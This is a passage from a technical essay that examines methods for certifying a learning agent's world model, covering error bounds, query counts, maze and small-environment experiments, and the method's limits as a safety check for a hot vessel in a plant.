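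More trials reduce only the first term. However many trials there are, exactly $r$ and exactly $r+1$ hot outcomes are almost equally likely when $r$ is near the most probable count, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 can pick either. "At most $k$" and "more than $k$" don't have this problem, and for these values the earlier bound is tighter with more than about 240 trials.

To certify a transition, the algorithm combines the ranges implied by all the agent's choices and checks whether the true probability lies inside, so it needs the true probability as an input. Lu and colleagues suggest getting it from a simulator, recorded data or targeted experiments, and say that their aim is to audit an agent, not to reconstruct its environment. But anyone who knows the true probability can subtract it from the estimate to get the exact error, so the bound is unnecessary. The check also uses only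 first actions, so it doesn't establish that the agent can carry out the rest of the goal.

A further theorem describes what can go wrong without an outside check. Suppose an agent's failure rate is really above $\gamma$ on a set of goals, but an observer assumes it is at most $\delta$, a smaller number, and looks for a model in which the agent's choices make sense. For goals that take at most $n$ steps, any such model must misplace more than

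$$\frac{(\gamma - \delta)\,M}{(2-\delta)\,n}$$

of the probability for at least one state-action pair, where $M$ is the best possible chance of success on one of the goals. The reason is that misplacing a share $\Delta$ at each step changes the chance of success by at most $n\Delta$, so a small error can't make a poor agent look good. With $\gamma = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$, $M = 0.8$ and ten steps, the model must misplace at least 1.7% somewhere. The guaranteed error is small, but the observer has no way to tell from the choices alone where it is or whether it is much larger.

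### Certifying only the transitions that matter

The number of questions needed to probe every transition grows with the size of the full transition table. With 49 trials per goal, a binary search for the switching point takes about six questions per entry, or more than $10^{26}$ in total for the 12-gauge plant. If the plant has factored dynamics and the engineer already knows the factoring, the engineer should be able to ask about single gauges instead. The 2.4 million probabilities in the ring example would then take about 14 million questions.

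Lu and colleagues argue that most transitions don't need certifying. Success at a long task often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website, choosing the right version of a product or submitting the order. An agent can be wrong about everything else and still succeed, so a guarantee for all transitions may fail because of errors that don't affect success.

An experiment in a maze of 625 cells illustrates this. After learning from 30,000 random steps, the agent took nearly the shortest route to a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but it ran into walls and went round in loops when the targets were a pen and paper at uncertified ones. Two tasks are weak evidence, though, and the certificates depended on knowing the maze's true probabilities.

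In a separate test on a 20-state environment with 100 trials, 29% of the transitions passed at a permitted failure rate of 0.1, and 7% passed at a rate of 0.01. Certified transitions had smaller errors than the rest, but the filter selects for small errors by checking each transition against the truth.

The argument is reasonable for predicting whether an agent will complete a known task, but much weaker for a safety check. Leaving a hot vessel uncooled is not a step towards any of the operators' goals, so nobody looking for critical steps would certify it.

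### Asking about a pair without trying it

An engineer could ask an agent about the hot vessel and stop it after its first action, without switching the cooling off. Whether the answer is correct depends on how often the agent fails at goals that involve this pair, and measuring that requires letting the agent carry out the trials. A single attempt at a 49-trial goal produces 49 outcomes for the pair, which are enough to estimate a probability of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.07. Confirming the theorem's premise therefore takes a larger number of dangerous experiments than measuring the probability directly. The engineer could instead infer the agent's competence from its success at other goals, but that assumes the competence generalises to the untried pair.

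A burst vessel also violates the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other, since no action repairs it. A question about a single trial doesn't require the agent to return to the state it started from, but the answer shows only whether the agent considers a burst more likely than not.

The method can still reveal what the agent expects. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts consistently with its own model, whether or not that model is right, the same questions recover the model to within the same error. An engineer could compare what the agent and a separately trained world model each predict for a hot vessel with the cooling off. If the predictions disagree, the engineer learns without an experiment that at least one is wrong. As with an ensemble, agreement is less informative if the agent and the world model both learned from the operators' records.
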